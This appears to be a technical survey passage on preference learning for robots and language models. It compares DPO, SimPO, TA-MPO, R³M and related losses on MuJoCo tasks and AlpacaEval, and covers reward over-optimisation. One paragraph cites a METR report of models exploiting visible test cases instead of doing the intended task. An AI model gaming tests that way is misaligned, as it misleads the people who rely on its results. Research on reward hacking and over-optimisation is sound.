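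Past a certain point, letting the policy move further does not help without more labels, and adding labels helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, by only 40%. The data supported slow growth much more clearly than this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one in log M explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and left policy training and human preferences to future work.

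### Simulated people

In AlpacaFarm (2023), Dubois and colleagues imitated human labellers with 13 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models and varied prompts, then flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. Before the flips, they agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, almost the same rate as an individual human labeller.

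Dubois and colleagues mainly tested whether methods would rank in the same order with simulated and human feedback. The rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 without the models they hadn't trained themselves. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they trained only four preference-learning methods on both kinds of label. Those four kept the same order.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the noisy simulated pool did, yet it was a worse simulator. With human labels and with the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With GPT-4 alone they didn't fall, and picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the results with human labels. Leaving out noise can hide over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues saw it even with deterministic labels. GPT-4's consistent labels were better for building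 a usable model. People chose the answers of a model trained on them 50% of the time, compared with 43% for one trained on the noisy pool.

GPT-4 then became a common stand-in for the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to study DPO and similar methods, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. Newer models have replaced GPT-4 as judges, and developers now use AI feedback to train models as well as to simulate people. In one current form, a model grades each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for that prompt.

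### Preferences alongside automatic checks

For some tasks, developers no longer need a stand-in, because a program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or run code against tests. Training on such results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", the work done on a model after pre-training. Lambert lists three main methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and, the newest, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

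Language-model training uses verifiable rewards to improve performance where a program can check the result, and preferences mostly to shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Lambert traces how training changed through three recipes: the one Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022; Tülu 3, which added verifiable rewards to the training of a general assistant; and DeepSeek R1, which used them on a much larger scale to train reasoning.

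An automatic check resembles MuJoCo's built-in reward more closely than a gold model does, and it can fail in the same way. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models exploited visible test cases instead of doing the intended task. PEBBLE's one-legged Walker similarly exploited its reward formula, and human comparisons supplied what the formula had missed. Preferences now play a similar role for language models, but in the usual locomotion benchmark they substitute for a reward that the researchers already have.

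## Experiments that carry findings from MuJoCo to language models

A few studies have tested the same preference-learning method on both simulated robots and language models. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) went furthest in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*. They used a simulated robot to work out what makes a good objective for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), then used the findings to design an objective for language models.

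### An Ant that must stop using one leg

Alfano and colleagues wanted a task that resembled fine-tuning a chatbot, where a competent model has to change its style. They took an Ant that had learned to run in the ordinary way, with a return of about 6,000, and added a large penalty for using its fourth leg. On this Three-Legged Ant task, the original agent gets 1,700, while a "target" agent trained on the new reward gets 3,900. The learner starts as the original agent and has to improve using 1,280 labelled pairs of 1,000-step episodes, without access to the simulator or the reward. Both episodes in a pair begin in the same state, much as two chatbot answers begin from the same prompt. (The experiments ran in Brax, a physics engine for large-scale simulation with its own versions of the MuJoCo robots.)

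A script labels the pairs using the Bradley-Terry model. Because the two agents' returns differ by about 2,200 points, it almost always labels the target agent's episode as preferred over the original agent's, so it works like an oracle. In the clean dataset, each pair has one episode from each agent. The noisy datasets are the same except that the script flips 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels. In the mixed-quality dataset, each episode comes from either agent at random, so about half the pairs compare two episodes from the same agent.

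The methods differ in how they use a pair. Plain fine-tuning imitates the preferred episode and ignores the other. CPO and ORPO also imitate it, but add a term that makes the preferred episode likelier than the rejected one. DPO compares the two episodes relative to a reference policy. SimPO compares them without a reference, using the average log-probability per step, and asks for a margin γ between them. These are the average returns of 25 agents per setting, with each method tuned separately for each dataset:

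| Method | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 2,530 | 1,519 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | 118 | −3,828 |
| CPO | 3,450 | 2,322 | 2,967 | 2,427 | 2,000 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,500 | 2,841 | 2,359 | 1,953 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,345 | 2,049 |

### A fine-tuning term protects against wrong labels

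Plain fine-tuning copies whichever episode is labeled as preferred, so its return falls gradually as more of the preferred episodes come from the original agent. The return is 3,287 when none of them do, 2,733 at 10%, 2,345 at 20%, 2,344 at 25% (the mixed data) and 2,049 at 30%.

SimPO fails much more severely. With 30% of labels flipped, its agents did far worse than the agent they started from. A flipped label makes SimPO lower the probability of a good episode, and nothing in its objective ties the policy to recorded behaviour, so probability can move to actions that appear in neither episode. CPO and ORPO, which include a fine-tuning term, stayed close to plain fine-tuning. The same term limited their performance on the mixed-quality data by making them copy some of the original agent's episodes.

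It is less clear whether fine-tuning beforehand gives the same protection. Alfano and colleagues say in one place that SimPO had no fine-tuning phase and in another that it ran for two passes over the data after ten passes of fine-tuning. If the second description is right, fine-tuning did not protect SimPO, and DPO's reference policy may explain why DPO held up better.

### A loss should not flatten too soon

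Three other objectives combine imitation with a comparison term and differ mainly in when that term stops having an effect. In RRHF, it stops once the preferred episode is more likely than the other. In SLiC-HF, it continues until the gap reaches a set margin. In LPO, a deliberately simple objective that Alfano and colleagues added as a test, it never stops. RRHF had a return of 2,789 on clean data and 1,730 with 10% of labels flipped, compared with 3,255 and 2,329 for SLiC-HF and 3,774 and 3,617 for LPO. LPO beat every existing method in the study in both settings.

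DPO's loss flattens gradually as z, the quantity inside its logistic function, increases. DPO weights each pair's gradient by 1 / (1 + eᶻ), which is 0.88 when z is −2 (the policy contradicts the label), 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.12 when z is 2. It therefore learns most from the labels its policy contradicts, which will often include the wrong ones.

Alfano and colleagues also used a program to search for better objectives within a family that includes DPO and ORPO. Small neural networks replaced some of the fixed functions in the loss. In each round, the program made 256 variants of the current objective, trained an agent with each, and shifted the objective towards the variants with the highest true returns. The search therefore tuned the objective on the true return, and on the Ant it trained 65,536 agents over 256 rounds.

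The objective that the program found using data with 30% flipped labels had a return of 3,931 on clean data and 3,417 with 30% of labels flipped. It behaves almost like the reverse of DPO. When the policy contradicts a label, the objective only trains it to imitate the preferred episode, and the comparison term grows stronger as the policy agrees more with the label. This probably helps for the same reason that RIME's filter does, since a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained model is more likely to be wrong.

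One result seems to conflict with the idea that fine-tuning protects against noise. When the program had to keep DPO's log-logistic function, it found versions of CPO that weight fine-tuning differently. According to the paper, the version found on noisy data gives fine-tuning a low weight, and the version found on mixed-quality data gives it a high weight. With 30% of labels flipped, the low-weight version scored 3,279 and the high-weight version scored −3,967. Either the paper's description reverses the weights, or the protection depends on more than the weight of the fine-tuning term.

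### TA-MPO on language models

For language models, Alfano and colleagues combined both lessons in an objective called TA-MPO, short for temporally-aware mirror preference optimisation. Training maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\log \pi(\tau_w) + \alpha \log \sigma\big(\beta[\log \pi(\tau_w) - \log \pi(\tau_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

where τ_w is the preferred answer or episode and τ_l the rejected one. The first term is fine-tuning. The other is a version of SimPO's comparison, whose margin γ keeps the pull strong after the preferred answer has become the likelier one. The weight α rises during training, so the model mostly imitates at first and mostly compares at the end.

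The three schedules tried for α were linear (t), quadratic (t²) and sigmoid (σ(20(t − 0.75))), where t is the fraction of training completed. Halfway through training, α is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.007 respectively. The sigmoid schedule therefore spends more than half of training on almost pure imitation, then switches quickly.

They trained two base models with 7 billion parameters, Gemma and Mistral, on two preference datasets. Another language model judged the answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. These are the percentages of wins, followed in brackets by win rates adjusted for answer length:

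| Method | Gemma, dpo-mix data | Gemma, capybara data | Mistral, dpo-mix data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.9 (21.9) | 29.2 (25.3) | 31.0 (21.7) |
| ORPO | 27.4 (21.5) | 28.2 (24.2) | 28.0 (21.1) |
| DPO | 30.7 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| SimPO | 32.5 (25.8) | 27.3 (23.6) | 28.1 (22.6) |
| TA-MPO, linear | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| TA-MPO, quadratic | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
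| TA-MPO, sigmoid | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) | 41.6 (30.6) |

TA-MPO with the sigmoid schedule had the highest raw win rate in all three settings and the highest length-adjusted rate in two. On Mistral, it beat DPO by a substantial 8.8 points. On Gemma with the capybara data, it led by 1.5 points, less than the standard error of about 1.7 on each score. These standard errors are about what 800 independent verdicts would give, so they probably reflect variation from the choice of test questions but not from retraining the models.

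The training settings may also have favoured TA-MPO. Alfano and colleagues tuned every method on the Ant, but they used largely fixed settings for the language models. DPO and SimPO made one pass over the comparison data, while TA-MPO made four passes at a learning rate a hundred times higher. Lower rates are common for DPO, but without tuning it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the objective. The table also omits the plain fine-tuning baseline.

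### Whether the rankings match

If the Ant were a good guide to language models, the schedule that did best on the Ant should have done well on text. The order was exactly reversed:

| TA-MPO schedule | Ant, clean | Ant, mixed quality | Ant, 10% flipped | Ant, 30% flipped | Rank in all three language settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 3,625 | 3,088 | 3,443 | 1,988 | 3 |
| Linear | 3,577 | 2,730 | 3,106 | 1,971 | 2 |
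| Sigmoid | 3,352 | 2,256 | 2,725 | 1,923 | 1 |

The sigmoid schedule performed best on language models, but on the Ant it was no better than plain fine-tuning in any of these settings, allowing for the standard errors. If a researcher had picked the quadratic schedule because of its Ant results, TA-MPO would have beaten all four older methods on raw win rate only with Mistral. DPO would have won every time on the length-adjusted measure. TA-MPO's success therefore depended on choosing the schedule by its results on text.

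With only three schedules, an exact reversal of their order would occur by chance one time in six. The order was the same in every setting within each domain, which makes random error a less likely explanation. But the settings share a robot or a pair of base models, and a different schedule might have worked best with a different robot.

The order of the four older methods is slightly more encouraging. On the clean Ant data, it was SimPO, DPO, CPO, ORPO. Raw win rates gave the same order for Gemma on the dpo-mix data, but not in the other two language settings, where the rank correlations with the clean Ant order were −0.2 and 0.4. The order for Gemma on the capybara data does match the Ant order when 10% or 20% of the Ant labels were flipped. More wrong labels in the capybara data would explain this match, but nobody measured its error rate, and none of the language experiments deliberately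 flipped labels.

These matches are easy to overrate because four methods can finish in only 24 different orders. If the results in the two domains were unrelated, the clean Ant's order would still match at least one of the three language settings about 12% of the time. The Ant produced four different orders across its five datasets. If a match with any of those orders counts, the chance of at least one match rises to 42%, and the chance of two, as occurred here, is about 7%. Even these figures treat the three language settings as independent, although two share a base model and two share a dataset. SimPO's position varied, but DPO beat CPO and CPO beat ORPO in every language setting and on the Ant with clean data and with 10% or 20% of labels flipped, which is the most stable pattern.

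Alfano and colleagues also trained randomly initialised Hopper agents on 5,120 pairs of clips from an expert and a poor agent, and the methods ranked differently than on the Ant. On clean data, DPO came last of the five methods with a return of 1,796, while the others got between 2,022 and 2,078. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO fell to 693, but SimPO still reached 1,794, close to CPO's 1,813. They say that Hopper confirmed their conclusions, but SimPO's resistance to noise there contradicts the Ant results, although they had given SimPO an unusually large margin on Hopper. DPO did much better on the Ant and on the language models, where training began from a competent policy. The starting policy may be the reason, although the robot and the amount of data also changed.

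### Whether the lessons carried over

Alfano and colleagues also tested the ingredients of TA-MPO separately on Gemma. To test whether it helps to keep optimising, they raised SimPO's margin from 0 to 10. This increased the raw win rate from 30.5% to 33.6% on the dpo-mix data but made no real difference on the capybara data (27.5% to 27.4%). Adding a fine-tuning term barely changed the rate on dpo-mix (30.6% to 30.3%) but raised it from 27.5% to 35.1% on capybara. They conclude that each insight transferred, but by raw win rate these two changes each clearly helped on only one dataset. The sigmoid schedule added another 4 to 5 points on both.

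In a more direct test, the researchers took the objectives that the program had found on the Ant and applied them to language models without redesigning them. The versions that amounted to CPO performed much like CPO. Those with a fully learned loss, which had done best on the Ant, performed poorly, though the paper gives no win rates for them.

Alfano and colleagues think these objectives overfitted to the Ant. The Ant recordings cover the relevant states and actions well, so an objective can keep pushing the policy towards the preferred behaviour without taking it outside the data. Language data is sparse compared with the range of possible answers, which makes greedy objectives more prone to over-optimisation. The learned functions also received only log-probabilities between −14 and −8 during the search, and they had irregular shapes outside that range. Constraining them to a regular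 shape there would help distinguish these explanations.

### Two robust losses on robots and text

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, found a method for handling wrong labels that helped in both domains. Their method, R³M, adds a correction δ to the predicted gap between two clips and charges λ|δ| for using it:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l + \delta) + \lambda|\delta|$$

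Here r_w and r_l are the summed learned rewards of the preferred and rejected clips. With the best δ, the gradient of each pair's loss with respect to r_w − r_l has magnitude at most λ. Under the usual loss, this magnitude is close to 1 when the network strongly favors the rejected clip.

The R³M experiments used ten runs per setting on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper in PyBullet, a simulator whose versions of these tasks are harder than Gym's. With the noisiest Bradley-Terry teacher, R³M raised the normalised return from 0.53 to 0.66 on Ant and from 0.79 to 0.89 on HalfCheetah. It offered little protection when a script flipped the labels on the clearest pairs. At the highest rate of these errors, HalfCheetah's return was 0.21 with R³M and 0.09 without it.

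Bukharin and colleagues added the same correction to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on human preferences. The win rate over the fine-tuned model rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. R³M also beat DPO when they flipped some of the labels at random. Filtering out suspect pairs was less consistent. It raised DPO's win rate to 62.6% for summaries but lowered it to 55.1% for dialogue.

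Some of their baselines also appear in the Three-Legged Ant study, which allows a rough comparison across papers. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers, and KTO gives less weight to labels the model cannot predict.

| Method | Return on clean Ant data | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 3,618 | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 3,528 | 59.9% | 57.7% |
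| SLiC-HF | 3,255 | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| KTO | 1,534 | 35.8% | 39.3% |

KTO came last everywhere, but the other three methods ranked in the opposite order on text from their order in MuJoCo. The differences on summaries are small and the two teams tuned their methods differently, so KTO's last place is the clearest agreement between the results.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, report gains from a loss that, like TA-MPO's, keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. They divide each pair's predicted gap by its own scaling factor. Training makes this factor large for clear preferences and small for close ones. At a predicted gap of 5, the usual loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.007, and a scaling factor of 5 raises that to 0.27. Over ten runs in PyBullet, the best return rose from 2,918 to 3,177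 on Ant and from 1,325 to 1,692 on Hopper. A DPO variant raised the dialogue win rate from 53.4% to 56.0%.

They also found that label accuracy was a poor criterion for choosing a reward model. On Hopper, choosing the ordinary model by accuracy instead of true return raised its accuracy from 92.1% to 93.2% but cut the agent's return from 1,325 to 745. With the new loss, selecting by accuracy reduced the simulated robots' returns less. The new loss also produced better language models than DPO when the researchers selected models by accuracy. The papers by Hong and colleagues and by Bukharin and colleagues share several authors and use the same simulated robots and base model, so their results are not independent evidence of transfer.

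DPO is also sensitive to random label errors on text. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's result on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8.7%, and a method that scores the risk of individual tokens limited the drop to 2.9%. The same error rate cut DPO's return on the Three-Legged Ant by 28%, but the sizes of the two drops can't be compared because one is a percentage of a win rate and the other is a percentage of a return.

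### Simulated and real signs of a strong preference

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on synthetic choices, human judgements of text and MuJoCo robots. It uses evidence of how strong each preference is, such as how quickly a person answered. Within a group of similar comparisons, for example those by one annotator, it ranks the pairs from the strongest preference to the weakest. The reward model then learns to give larger gaps to stronger preferences. If the predicted gaps for two pairs are s₁ and s₂, in order of strength, the probability of the correct ranking is

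$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero and pushes both predicted gaps above zero. With a single pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

With simulated response times on synthetic choices, ResponseRank matched the ordinary method using 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times did not help. On RewardBench 2, a test of language reward models, the ordinary method scored 52.6 over 30 runs, while ResponseRank scored 47.2 with real response times and 47.7 with random strengths. The annotators had also rated several qualities and written justifications, so their response times included much more than the choice itself.

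Agreement between annotators was a better signal and raised the score to 55.6. Using this signal, ResponseRank matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs. But the signal came from four people judging each pair, so labelling 70% of the pairs this way took 2.8 times as many judgements as labelling every pair once.

In MuJoCo, the script supplied the true difference in return as the strength, which no real annotator could match. The final return over five runs rose from 5,084 to 5,345 on HalfCheetah and from 21 to 168 on Swimmer, but fell from 2,532 to 2,364 on Walker2d. The highest return during training, however, rose on Walker2d from 2,961 to 3,742. All these differences in final return are within the uncertainty. The robot results therefore add little to the evidence from text, where 30 runs showed a clear benefit from agreement and none from response times.

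### Choosing which pairs to label

Results on choosing informative pairs are as mixed for language models as they were for simulated robots. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit over random choice when new labels are collected throughout DPO training. It attributes this to base models that are already capable and generate varied answers. The experiments covered one selection strategy and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

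*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) reports the opposite, with uncertainty-based selection beating the ordinary method over three runs. But the ordinary method predicted only 56% of test labels correctly, so the advantage may not hold against a stronger baseline.
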